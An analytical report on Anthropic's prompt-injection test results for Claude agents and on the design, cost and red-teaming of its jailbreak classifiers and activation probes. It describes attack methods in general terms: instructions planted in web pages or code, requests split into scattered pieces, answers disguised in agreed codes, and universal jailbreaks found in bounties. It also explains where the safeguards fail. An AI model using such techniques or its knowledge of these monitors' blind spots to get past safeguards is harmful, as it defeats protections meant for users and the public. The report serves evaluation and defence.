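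Anthropic also runs the tests with safeguards, mainly small detectors called probes that flag incoming text resembling a planted instruction. The July browser test used auto mode, which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

In the table, the first number in each cell is the share of attempts that succeeded and the second is the share of scenarios broken at least once.

| Surface, model and month of the card | Thinking on | Thinking off | Thinking on, with safeguards | Thinking off, with safeguards |
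|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Opus 4.6, February | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Coding, Sonnet 4.6, May | 12.7% / 90.0% | 45.3% / 100% | 3.0% / 80.0% | 8.7% / 100% |
| Coding, Opus 4.8, May | 7.0% / 57.5% | 17.4% / 95.0% | 2.1% / 37.5% | 4.1% / 65.0% |
| Coding, Opus 5, July | 0.56% / 32.5% | 0.41% / 20.0% | 0.18% / 10.0% | 0.18% / 10.0% |
| Computer use, Opus 4.6, February | 17.8% / 78.6% | 20.0% / 85.7% | 9.7% / 57.1% | 10.0% / 64.3% |
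| Computer use, Sonnet 4.6, May | 12.0% / 42.9% | 14.4% / 64.3% | 6.2% / 64.3% | 6.3% / 78.6% |
| Computer use, Opus 4.8, May | 7.1% / 50.0% | 6.2% / 64.3% | 5.1% / 57.1% | 3.8% / 64.3% |
| Computer use, Opus 5, July | 0.54% / 7.1% | 0.39% / 7.1% | 0.25% / 7.1% | 0.43% / 7.1% |
| Browser, Opus 4.6, February | 0.29% / 2.1% | 0.49% / 2.8% | not reported | 0.08% / 0.8% |
| Browser, Sonnet 4.6, May | 50.7% / 76.0% | 47.3% / 76.7% | 23.6% / 46.5% | 12.5% / 30.2% |
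| Browser, Opus 4.8, May | 31.5% / 62.8% | 17.8% / 46.5% | 0.5% / 3.9% | 0% / 0% |
| Browser, Opus 5, July | 3.7% / 8.5% | 4.3% / 11.6% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Comparisons along a row are more reliable than those down a column, because Anthropic changed the attacks and safeguards between cards. For example, the February browser test used an older set of 389 scenarios. The May and July results without safeguards are comparable, since the July card repeats the May figures for Opus 4.8.

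### How much depends on the attacker

Opus 4.6 faced a stronger attacker in computer use than in coding. Anthropic had asked Gray Swan for the stronger attacker because the old one no longer worked on Opus 4.5 with thinking on. Against the old attacker, Opus 4.6 with thinking on had an attack success rate of zero in computer use. The technology site VentureBeat correctly reported the card's success rates for attacks on Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface: 17.8% for one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th, and 57.1% by the 200th with safeguards. But it wrongly presented them as the result of moving "that same attack" from coding, where the rate was also zero.

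The zero in coding also depended on the attacker's strength. By May, the standard version of Shade could not find successful coding attacks against Anthropic's latest models, so Anthropic and Gray Swan trained a stronger version against a set of older models. The stronger version succeeded against Opus 4.7, a newer model than Opus 4.6, in 60% of the scenarios when the model had thinking on.

The sample is also small. The 78.6% with thinking on is 11 of 14 scenarios, and the 85.7% with thinking off is 12 of 14. With thinking on, all 200 attempts failed in the other three scenarios, so the average of 17.8% hides large differences in difficulty between scenarios.

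Chance also has a large effect on the number of broken scenarios, because one success in 200 attempts is enough to count a scenario as broken. With thinking on, safeguards roughly halved the share of successful attempts against Sonnet 4.6 in computer use, but the number of broken scenarios rose from six to nine. For Opus 4.8, the number rose from seven to eight because one scenario went from no successes in 200 attempts to one.

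### What thinking changes

The contrast between coding and browser use is clearest for Opus 4.8. In coding, switching thinking on cut the share of attack attempts that succeeded from 17.4% to 7.0%, and the number of broken scenarios from 38 to 23 out of 40. In the browser, it raised the share from 17.8% to 31.5%, and the number of broken scenarios from 60 to 81 out of 129. Neither difference looks like chance. The share of browser scenarios broken rose by 16 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 12.

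The benefit in coding is consistent across models. Thinking also helped Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and in most cases it cut the share of successful attempts by about half or more. The exceptions are models that the attacker hardly ever broke with thinking on or off.

The harm from thinking is much less consistent in the browser. Of the nine models with browser results for both settings across the three cards, five did worse with thinking on and four did better. Apart from Opus 4.8, no model's share of successful attempts changed by more than about four points. Opus 4.8 may therefore be unusual, and its result is weak evidence that thinking is generally dangerous in a browser.

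Thinking has no consistent effect in computer use either. The February card reports 41.8% for Sonnet 4.5 with thinking on and 19.0% with it off, while the July card reports 2.3% for Sonnet 5 with thinking on and 6.0% with it off. Sonnet 4.6 differed little, with 12.0% on and 14.4% off. Two or three of the 14 scenarios could account for much of this variation.

Thinking also made Opus 4.6 less robust on a benchmark of attacks from Gray Swan's 2025 public competition. Attackers broke 21.7% of the scenarios within 100 attempts with thinking on, and 14.8% with it off. Anthropic could not explain this because Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private, but it noted that thinking had made earlier Claude models more robust. However, in the card's browser results, thinking had slightly raised the attack success rate for both Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. On the Gray Swan benchmark in May, Opus 4.8 was more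 robust with thinking on (9.6%) than off (14.4%). The benchmark had only 19 scenarios, and Anthropic has since retired it because its newer models were too hard to break with these attacks.

Turning thinking on or off makes little difference to Opus 5's robustness. In computer use, all the successful attacks came from a single scenario, about 15 of 200 attempts with thinking on and 11 with it off. In the browser, attackers succeeded in 11 of 129 scenarios with thinking on and 15 with it off, a difference well within chance.

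Replacing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 therefore protected browser agents far more than changing the thinking setting did. With thinking on, the share of attack attempts that succeeded fell from 31.5% to 3.7%. Anthropic doesn't say what caused the improvement. Different training is the likely reason, but general progress in capability can't fully explain it. With thinking on, 29.7% of browser attempts succeeded against Mythos 5, one of the company's most capable models at the time, compared with only 0.93% against Sonnet 5.

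### Why the surfaces might differ

Anthropic does not explain why thinking helped Opus 4.8 in coding and hurt it in the browser. The explanations below are conjecture.

Planted instructions may be easier to recognise in code than on web pages. An instruction to upload a password stands out in a source file comment, and a model that thinks can notice that the user never asked for this. Web pages are full of legitimate instructions, such as to confirm an address or accept the terms before continuing, so a planted step can look like part of the procedure. A model that thinks hard about how to finish the task may conclude that the step is necessary and take it. In OpenAI's tests, longer thinking protected o1 against instructions planted in a web page, but those instructions were only to output a single word unrelated to the task.

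Another possibility is that thinking makes the agent better at carrying out the attack, as it sometimes did for o1 in arithmetic. The program that scores the browser results checks only whether the agent completed the action, so an agent without thinking might obey the planted text, fail partway through, and be counted as robust. To test this, Anthropic could count the runs in which the agent began to comply as well as those in which it finished.

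The attacks may also suit one setting better than the other. The red-teamers found the browser attacks by working against Opus 4.7, and Gray Swan trained the coding attacker on older models, but Anthropic doesn't say whether those models had thinking switched on. An attack developed against a model that thinks could contain arguments aimed at its reasoning. However, Opus 4.7 itself was about as easy to break with thinking on (40.0%) as with it off (41.1%), which counts against this explanation for the browser attacks.

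Greater exposure to planted text is an unlikely cause. An agent that thinks might explore more pages and so come across more of it, but in May Anthropic counted only the attacks that the model had seen.

The type of task can't be the whole explanation, because Jia and colleagues found that thinking helped some models and hurt others on the same kind of task. A company that deploys an agent has to measure the effect of thinking for its own model and use, and measure it again when it changes the model.

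### Zero successes in the browser

In the browser, safeguards had a larger effect than the thinking setting. With thinking on, they cut the share of successful attempts against Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%. With thinking off, they cut it from 17.8% to the zero that Anthropic reported.

The same applies to the best-known result for Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of zero across 129 scenarios, which is correct but holds only with auto mode on. Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 also scored zero in auto mode, and Opus 4.8 let through one attack in 1,290 attempts. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 failed in 71 of the 129 scenarios, so its protection clearly came from auto mode, not the model.

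Results for users who don't switch on auto mode fall somewhere between the published figures. Anthropic says Claude Cowork, the product it used for this test, always runs with at least the probes, so the results without safeguards don't apply to any real Cowork user. But the July card has no browser results for Opus 5 with probes alone.

Even with auto mode, the result of zero covers only a limited set of attacks. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of such attacks, the true share of breakable scenarios could still be as high as 2.3%. The scenarios are also not a sample of what an attacker would try next. Anthropic calls the evaluation adaptive, but the red-teamers adapted their attacks to Opus 4.7, and the unchanged figures for Opus 4.8 suggest that Anthropic used the same attacks again in July. Attacks adapted to Opus 5 and its safeguards might do much better, as adaptive attacks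 did against the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested.

Anthropic could test this with a contest like the week-long one it held with Gray Swan before releasing Opus 4.8. Expert red-teamers won prizes for breaking several models, without knowing which model they faced. The Claude models ran at high thinking effort and without extra safeguards. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8's robustness fell between that of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and that it was more robust than comparable models from other developers. The equivalent contest for Opus 5 had not started when the July card appeared.

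In defence of these tests, Anthropic points out that Shade has advantages that real attackers usually lack. It practises on the same scenarios used in the test and gets 200 attempts, while an outsider doesn't know how a company has set up its agent and risks detection with every try. This is a fair point about an attack on one company, but it is less reassuring about an attack placed on a public web page, which thousands of agents may read. The attacker then gets thousands of attempts without refining anything, and even a success rate of 0.1% would produce victims.

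Safeguards also raise false alarms, and Anthropic has accepted slightly weaker protection to reduce them. When it released Opus 4.5, its older safeguards cut the attack success rate in an earlier browser test only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while improved ones cut it to 1.4%, according to Anthropic's page on prompt injection defences. The safeguards it introduced in February produced 15 times fewer false alarms in real traffic, but attackers broke Opus 4.6 in three of 389 scenarios instead of one. Anthropic doesn't give the underlying false alarm rate, so customers can't tell how often the safeguards interrupt honest work.

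### A benchmark across developers

The July card also compares Claude with models from other companies, using a benchmark that grew out of a public competition. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the competition in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*. They work at Gray Swan, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The benchmark has 28 new scenarios in coding, computer use and other tool use, in which the attacker tries to cause irreversible harm, such as deleting data or sending money. The organisers kept 1,130 of the attacks that participants submitted, each of which worked on many models.

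Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8. The rates were 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Among models not made by Anthropic, Meta's Muse Spark did best, at 16.5%. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts against Opus 5.

The Claude models had no additional safeguards, while the others ran as their developers offer them to the public, possibly with safeguards that Anthropic can't see. Any such safeguards would have lowered the other models' rates, so they can't explain Claude's lead, and the results may understate it. However, when attackers have practised on a model during the competition, their attacks fit it especially well, which raises that model's rate. Anthropic warns that the results for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro are not comparable for this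 reason.

Anthropic writes that "we evaluated" the Claude models in the July tests but doesn't say who tested the rest. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 says that Gray Swan ran a larger version. All models in both versions had thinking on, so the results don't measure what thinking contributes.

The larger version has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, and leaves out models that attackers had practised on. Opus 5 did worse on it: attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 4.8% of the time, compared with 2.0% on the smaller version. The most likely reason is that the attacks were harder, since a released model's weights do not normally change. Fable 5.1 had the lowest attack success rate, at 1.0%. The best model from another developer was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

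These figures describe a system with more than one model. When a classifier for cyberattacks or biology blocks a request to Fable 5.1, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. This happened in 23% of all test runs and about half of the coding runs. It does not seem to have affected the result, since attacks succeeded in one of the 1,653 runs that Opus 4.8 took over and four of the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 handled itself.

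Graphical interfaces remained the most vulnerable setting. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of computer-use cases, 0.3% of coding cases and no cases involving other tools. The September browser test still used the attacks found against Opus 4.7, which Anthropic reports continue to work on newer models when no additional safeguards are in place.

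## Anthropic's first input and output classifiers, and their 23.7% overhead

In the browser tests, separate checks on Claude's work did more to stop prompt injections than thinking did. Anthropic had earlier built similar checks against jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two classifiers, one for what the user sends and one for what the model writes. They were meant to prevent universal jailbreaks that would help people without specialist training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

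### A written list and the examples made from it

The developers start with a constitution, a list in plain English of what the classifiers should block and what they should allow. The one for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring, producing or dispersing the most tightly controlled chemicals, but permits explanations of household cleaning products and school chemistry. It also lists hacking and counterfeiting as harmless, because these classifiers are meant to block only help with chemical weapons. The main model's own safety training has to deal with other crimes.

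A language model that hasn't been trained to refuse then writes requests for every category on the list, with harmful and harmless answers to each. Other programs translate these examples, paraphrase them, or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers add ordinary requests from contractors and train the classifiers on the whole collection.

Adding examples generated from the permitted half of the list improved robustness by more than 40%. Without them, a classifier has trouble distinguishing a chemistry lesson from instructions for making nerve gas, so the developer has to make it less sensitive to avoid blocking the lesson.

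The input classifier is a language model that receives the whole conversation with a description of its task and outputs a single token as its verdict. It also blocks users' attempts to agree on a secret code with the main model. The output classifier doesn't receive the user's messages, so it might not recognise a forbidden answer written in that code.

### Scoring an answer while the model writes it

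Chatbots display an answer as the model writes it, and a check that ran only at the end would make users wait for the whole answer. The output classifier therefore gives a new score after every token. The score estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the score exceeds a threshold.

In training, each answer of $T$ tokens has one label $y$, which is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. If $p_t$ is the classifier's estimate after $t$ tokens, training minimises

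$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(y,p_t)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}.$$

The first term penalises every estimate that is far from the label. Because even the opening words of a harmful answer are labelled harmful, the classifier learns to raise its score early. The second term trains it to keep predicting the next token, which makes training more stable.

In use, only the highest score so far matters, because one score above the threshold ends the answer. But training on the highest score alone can be unstable, since the classifier then learns from a single token in each answer. Sharma and colleagues combine the two. If $s_t$ is the raw score at token $t$, they set

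$$p_t=(1-\omega)\,s_t+\omega\max_{\tau\le t}s_\tau$$

and raise $\omega$ from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training.

When the output classifier stops an answer halfway, the user has already seen part of it. In a test with 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the researchers took the answers that only the output classifier had caught and cut each one off where the classifier would have stopped it. An automatic judge found harmful information in 117 of these fragments, or 1.17% of all attempts.

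### Where the 23.7% comes from

The overhead is the cost of running both classifiers as a percentage of the cost of running the main model. Sharma and colleagues estimated it from Anthropic's list prices and the average length of 1,000 exchanges on Claude.ai, the company's chatbot. The main model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and both classifiers were versions of the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Haiku* page, Haiku cost $0.80 per million tokens read and $4 per million written. If Sonnet cost $3 and $15, the calculated overhead is within a tenth of a percentage point of the published 23.7%.

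| Model | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 19,323 | 607 | 6.71 cents |
| Input classifier | 19,323 | 1 | 1.55 cents |
| Output classifier | 607 | 0 | 0.05 cents |

The input classifier accounts for about 97% of the added compute because it processes everything the main model does, including earlier messages and attached documents. The output classifier, which scores the answer, adds less than 1% to the main model's compute.

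At these prices, processing an input token with the guard costs 27% as much as with the main model, which is the best public indication of their relative sizes. The overhead can approach 27% for a long document with a one-word answer, or 5% for a short question with a very long answer. The 23.7% figure therefore describes Claude.ai at the time, where the model processed about 32 input tokens for each output token. The percentage would be lower for a reasoning model that generates thousands of tokens of thinking, even if the output classifier also checks the thinking.

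Prices are only a rough measure of computation. *Claude 3.5 Haiku price drops by 20%* (Willison, 2024) notes that Anthropic charged $1 and $5 for Haiku until December 2024. At those prices, the estimated overhead would have been about 30% for the same computation. The estimate also assumes an efficient implementation in which the output classifier checks each complete answer once.

The researchers also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself as the guard, with instructions and, in one version, 32 examples, but no special training. By the same calculation, this would add about 90% to the cost of each exchange. It stopped fewer attacks and blocked more harmless conversations than the trained Haiku classifiers. Training the guard once therefore replaced much of the computation on every request. Among trained classifiers, however, larger ones still did better, so a provider that shrinks its guard gives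 up some robustness.

### People against the prototype

In the first of two tests, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early prototype. It recruited them through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws, and about 183 actively took part over two months. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single method that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

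None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six, but when the researchers required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report answered more than five. Sharma and colleagues estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The often-quoted "over 3,000 hours" is the low end of that range. They calibrated the estimate on participants' self-reported hours, which may be too high.

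The researchers also found that the best reports mostly relied on exploiting the automatic grading, much as o1's adaptive attacker may have done. One other report seemed to answer every question, but a bug had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. The researchers excluded this report because the classifiers had worked, which is reasonable in a test of classifiers, but an attacker would still have received the information. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) treats failures of this kind as real vulnerabilities.

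The prototype also refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. No company could sell a chatbot that turns down nearly half of what people ask.

### Automated attacks on the improved version

The second test used the Haiku classifiers with the chemical-weapons list. The researchers took ten forbidden questions and combined known jailbreak techniques, new ones from their own testing, and changes such as translation to produce thousands of attacks. They kept only those that worked on a model without safety training. Anthropic's post about the paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 86% of 10,000 such prompts succeeded against Claude alone and 4.4% succeeded against Claude with classifiers. No single technique succeeded on all ten questions.

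Some of the attacks used techniques that the researchers had deliberately kept out of the training data, so the classifiers had generalised beyond the techniques they were trained on. But the attacks were not adapted to the defence. The researchers also seem to have set the blocking thresholds on the same attacks, which may make the result look slightly better than it is.

On 5,000 ordinary conversations from Claude.ai, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. Anthropic notes that this increase is not statistically significant. But if the model was tested on the same conversations with and without the classifiers, they could only add refusals, and 19 extra refusals in 5,000 suggest a true increase of between 0.24 and 0.59 points.

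Working chemists would also notice the classifiers far more than most customers would, a difference the average obscures. Of 1,000 conversations about chemistry, the classifiers blocked 3.4% that Claude had been willing to answer. They wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a graduate-level test, compared with 1.5% of easier chemistry questions.

### Why the first result doesn't carry over

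People spent thousands of hours attacking a different system from the one with a 23.7% overhead and few extra refusals. Summaries of this work easily conflate the two tests.

| | Prototype | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Guard models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Forbidden subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Attackers | About 183 active participants | Automatically generated prompts |
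| Result | No universal jailbreak | Attack success cut from 86% to 4.4% |
| Refusals on Claude.ai | About 44% of traffic | 0.38 points more than without classifiers |

The changes that made the system practical to run could also have made it easier to break, because a smaller classifier is less capable and a system that blocks far fewer conversations may also let more attacks through.

Sharma and colleagues linked the two tests by replaying a sample of prompts from the human test against several systems. Against a model with only ordinary safety training, 14% of the prompts succeeded. The prototype's classifiers let through 0.5%, and classifiers built with the improved method let through even fewer while refusing about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. This is encouraging, but the participants wrote those prompts to beat the prototype and would have tried other approaches against the new classifiers.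 Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the replay may not be representative.

### The public challenge of February 2025

A public challenge from 3 to 10 February 2025 came closer to a human test of the improved method. Anyone could attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers meant to block chemical weapons content. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions. Of the 13,960 people who tried, 339 got past the first question, and together those 339 spent roughly 3,700 hours.

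Nobody completed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had found a universal jailbreak. It considered a second participant's method borderline and decided that the other two had not found universal jailbreaks. Anthropic paid the four participants $55,000 in total.

The challenge produced a universal jailbreak after an effort similar to that in the first test, though the comparison is loose because the questions and participants differed. Attackers in the challenge had two advantages over real ones, since an automatic grader told them whether an answer was good enough and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. Real attackers have no deadline, but they would have to test the instructions in a laboratory, and Anthropic might close the gap in the meantime.

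Anthropic estimates that each of the four winners needed at least 33 hours to break the system, and 50 on average. It also argues that the jailbreaks produced poorer answers than an unprotected model would have given. Its scores support this for seven of the eight questions, but on the second, the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher than the unprotected model's, 4.8 against 4.4. Participants moved on as soon as an answer passed, so the scores don't measure how much detail they could have extracted with more effort.

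Anthropic put classifiers of this kind into production in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, at first only against biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the added computation as "moderate" but gives no figure. The production classifiers were smaller than those in the challenge and had a lower target for false alarms, and Anthropic warned that this might make them less robust.

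### Whether the protection is worth its price

The argument for accepting the overhead is that a weapon that kills thousands of people would outweigh the slight increase in compute across a great many conversations. The classifiers don't have to be perfect, because an amateur building such a weapon would need dozens of correct answers over weeks or months, and one wrong answer could ruin the project.

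Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 95% chance of completing a step with full instructions and a 50% chance with partial ones. The best participant in the first test got full detail on six of the ten questions. If the attacker likewise gets full instructions for 60% of the steps and partial ones for the rest, the average chance per step falls from 95% to 77%. This reduction compounds with each step, and in their simulation of a 50-step process, the chance of completing every step falls by a median factor of about 100,000.

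They present this as an illustration, and its weak point is that it assumes the steps are independent. Someone with a universal jailbreak gets good answers to most questions at once, so the small losses no longer multiply in the same way. We can therefore learn little from the model about the attack that the classifiers are meant to prevent. A real attacker could also ask again after a failed step.

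The case against the classifiers is that they add compute to every request, though hardly any users pose the threat. If one request in a million came from a would-be weapons maker (an invented figure), then for each such request the classifiers would use as much compute as the model uses to answer 237,000 ordinary ones. Nobody knows the true figure, and Anthropic itself writes that solid real-world statistics on the risk don't exist, so it cannot show that the benefit outweighs the added compute. The protection is also worth less if an attacker can get similar help from an open-weight model without classifiers.

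Anthropic tried to limit the burden by blocking only a narrow range of content and exempting vetted organisations with a legitimate need. The exemptions help some of the scientists whose work the classifiers would interrupt, but they don't reduce the computation spent on everyone else. The original paper described the overhead and extra refusals as compatible with practical use. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported that both had limited the system's viability. It also described new weaknesses and a design that needs much less computation.

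## How Anthropic cut the cost of its classifiers in 2026

The first classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues described a replacement that costs roughly a thirtieth as much. The first stage of their work closed gaps that attackers had found, which made the system more expensive, and later stages brought the cost down.

### What two separate checks miss

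Further testing turned up two ways around the 2025 design, whose output classifier never saw the user's messages.

In a reconstruction attack, the user breaks a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, scatters them through a longer text such as a computer program, and asks the model to put them together, so the input classifier has nothing suspicious to flag. In an output obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to disguise its answer. In the museum example, a child could agree with the chatbot to name each room after a fruit. "Look under the pear" would then tell the child where the treasure is, but a guard who hears only the answer would have no reason to stop it. Attackers used the same method to get the model to refer to chemicals as food flavourings.

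Government testers found similar weaknesses. They built universal jailbreaks that hid forbidden text in pieces within a wider context, and Anthropic used the findings to improve its filters, according to the company's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

Attackers who disguise their requests get worse answers, because a model that has to decode a request and encode its answer has less capacity left for the problem itself. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with Claude Opus 4 on the hardest part of GPQA, the graduate-level science test. The model normally answered 74.2% of the questions correctly, but it answered 49% correctly under one attack and 32.3% under another, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Neither attack used a code that only the questioner could read, so the test doesn't cover the food-flavouring trick. The gap between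 the two attacks worries the researchers because it suggests that someone could devise a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

### One classifier for question and answer

The remedy was an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the conversation that led to it. It first scores the user's prompt alone, as the old input classifier did. While Claude writes, it scores the answer in batches of tokens, each time with the whole conversation as context. Prompt caching stores the results of processing earlier text, so the classifier doesn't have to reprocess that text for every batch.

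Classifying the whole exchange helps against both attacks. The pieces of a scattered request often become recognisable once the model starts to assemble them, and a strange answer about flavourings is easier to identify next to the message that set up the code. Anthropic's existing input classifier worked on whole exchanges without new training, so the researchers used it for that and dropped the output classifier.

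The researchers then paid people to attack the old and new designs. Participants had to find one method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. As in 2025, an answer passed if it had at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. The researchers called a method a high-risk flaw if it produced passing answers to more than five questions.

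Attackers found 13 high-risk flaws in the old design in 695,000 queries, and two in the exchange classifier in 226,000. Attacks using four of the 13 flaws succeeded on all eight questions, and the attackers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each attack. Only one attack on the exchange classifier succeeded on all eight, and it took 100 hours.

The new design used about 50% more compute. Cunningham and colleagues attribute the increase to checking answers with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is larger than the model that did this before. That can't fully explain the increase if answers still made up only about 3% of the text, as they did in 2025. Checking a batch against a long stored conversation also takes compute, even with caching, and this may account for much of the increase, but the paper doesn't report how much compute each part used.

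### A cheap screen before the expensive check

Nearly all conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running the full classifier on every one is wasteful. A cascade puts a cheaper classifier in front. It screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to the expensive one. If the first stage costs $c_1$ per exchange, the second costs $c_2$, and the first passes on a fraction $f$ of the traffic, the average cost is

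$$\text{cost}=c_1+f\,c_2.$$

In the first version, the screening model was about a third the size of the second-stage classifier and passed on about 10% of exchanges. Together the two stages used about $\tfrac13c_2+0.1\,c_2\approx0.43\,c_2$ of compute, less than half of what running the second stage on everything would use. The screening model accounted for 77% of that total. Reducing the second stage's compute or sending it fewer exchanges could save at most the other 23%, so any larger saving had to come from the screening model.

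A screen can tolerate far more false alarms than a classifier that blocks people. If it wrongly flags a question about pool chlorine, the second stage lets the question through, and the customer never notices. The researchers could therefore set the first threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of the attacks in their own test collections.

But the screen must catch almost every attack, because the second stage never receives the attacks the screen misses. If the screen misses 3% of attacks and the second stage misses 5% of those it receives, together they miss nearly 8%, more than the second stage would have missed alone. A cascade saves money but loses some protection, and the screen's low threshold keeps that loss small.

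Attackers found five high-risk flaws in the cascade in 569,000 queries, almost exactly the same rate as for the single exchange classifier, but they needed less time, 33 hours on average. None of the five flaws produced answers to all eight questions at the required level. However, the bounty results understate what a skilled team can do. According to a footnote in the paper, expert attackers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

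The cascade cost 5.4 times less than the single exchange classifier, partly because the researchers had moved the second stage to a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and made the software around it more efficient. They say these changes alone made the second stage about three times cheaper. Multiplying that by the cascade's factor of 2.3 gives about 7, not 5.4, so at least one of the published figures must be rough. Even so, the newer model and more efficient software contributed about as much to the saving as the two-stage design did.

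### Probes that reuse the main model's work

For the final version, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the screening model with a linear probe, the kind of detector that Ri and colleagues used to predict refusals. A language model has dozens of layers, and for each token every layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The model needs these numbers to write its answer and normally discards them afterwards. A probe multiplies each one by a weight learned in training and adds up the results. If $\psi_t$ stands for the activations at token $t$ from all layers together, the score is

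$$z_t=W^\top\psi_t+b,$$

where $W$ holds the weights and $b$ is a constant. A high score means that the exchange is probably harmful. A standard function, $\sigma$, converts the score into a probability, so that 0 becomes 50%, −4 about 2% and +4 about 98%.

#### Smoothing over tokens

A single odd word can make a probe's score jump. Because one flag is enough to stop an answer, such jumps would cause many false alarms. During training, the researchers therefore averaged the score over the last $M=16$ tokens:

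$$\bar z_t=\frac1M\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}z_{t-k}.$$

If one token scores +20 and the 15 before it each score −4, the average is −2.5 and the exchange still counts as harmless. Actual instructions for building a weapon keep the score high for many tokens, which raises the average. In Anthropic's tests, averaging over much longer windows did worse, as did using no averaging.

In deployment, the system uses a running average that gives older tokens gradually less weight, so it needs to store only one number per conversation instead of the last 16 scores.

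#### Sparing harmless openings

A probe has to score every token, but its training data has only one label for each exchange. Two answers might open with the same paragraph on laboratory safety, then continue with a school experiment in one case and instructions for a nerve agent in the other. If both kinds of answer are equally common and every token counts equally in training, the best score for the shared paragraph is 50%, even though it is harmless. The 2025 output classifier had this problem because it was trained with even the first words of a harmful answer labelled as harmful.

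The new method gives each position a weight that depends on its own score. The training loss for an exchange with label $y$ is

$$\sum_t w_t\,\ell\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big),\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}.$$

Here $\ell$ measures how far the estimate is from the label, and $\tau$, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores.

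Suppose a harmful answer has 100 positions in its opening that score −4 and ten later positions that score +4. With equal weights, the opening accounts for nearly all of the loss, and training pushes its scores up. With the new weights, each later position gets about 3,000 times the weight of an opening position, and the whole opening gets 0.3% of the total. The probe can therefore give the opening safety paragraph low scores with almost no penalty, as long as it gives the harmful instructions high ones.

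In a harmless answer, the same weights fall on any stretch that the probe wrongly scores as dangerous. The severe penalty there matches how the system works in practice, where one false alarm stops the answer no matter how well the probe scored the rest.

Both changes helped separately and worked best together. The combined method also did better than the loss that Anthropic had used for its 2025 output classifier. When the probe used all the layers, about 1.4% of the attacks in a stored collection got past it, and every version with fewer layers did worse.

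#### What a probe costs

To show how little compute a probe needs, Cunningham and colleagues estimated the amount for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. A probe does one multiplication and one addition per activation, so a probe on all $L$ layers of a model with $d$ activations per layer takes $2Ld$ operations per token. With 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, that is about 377,000 operations. A separate classifier the size of Gemma 3 4B would need about 8 billion per token, roughly two per parameter.

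The figures for the larger model are wrong. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers with 5,376 activations each, according to Ji's *Gemma explained* (2025). The Gemma Team's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists parameter counts but not the number or width of the layers. The figure of 46 layers matches the previous generation, Gemma 2 27B, according to that model's configuration file on Hugging Face.

With the correct figures, the probe needs about 667,000 operations per token. The parameter counts in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* support the figure for the separate classifier, since the smaller model has about 3.9 billion parameters without its image encoder. The classifier therefore takes about 12,000 times as much computation as the probe, not 21,000 times. The error makes no practical difference, because the probe needs almost no computation by either estimate.

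The probe adds little compute only when the main model's activations are already available, so only a company that runs the model can use it this way. The company also has to train a new probe for each model, because the weights fit one model's activations. Training takes few resources, though. The probe reached its best performance with about a quarter of the available examples, and the researchers could test several versions at once on the same activations.

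### Why a probe and a classifier make different mistakes

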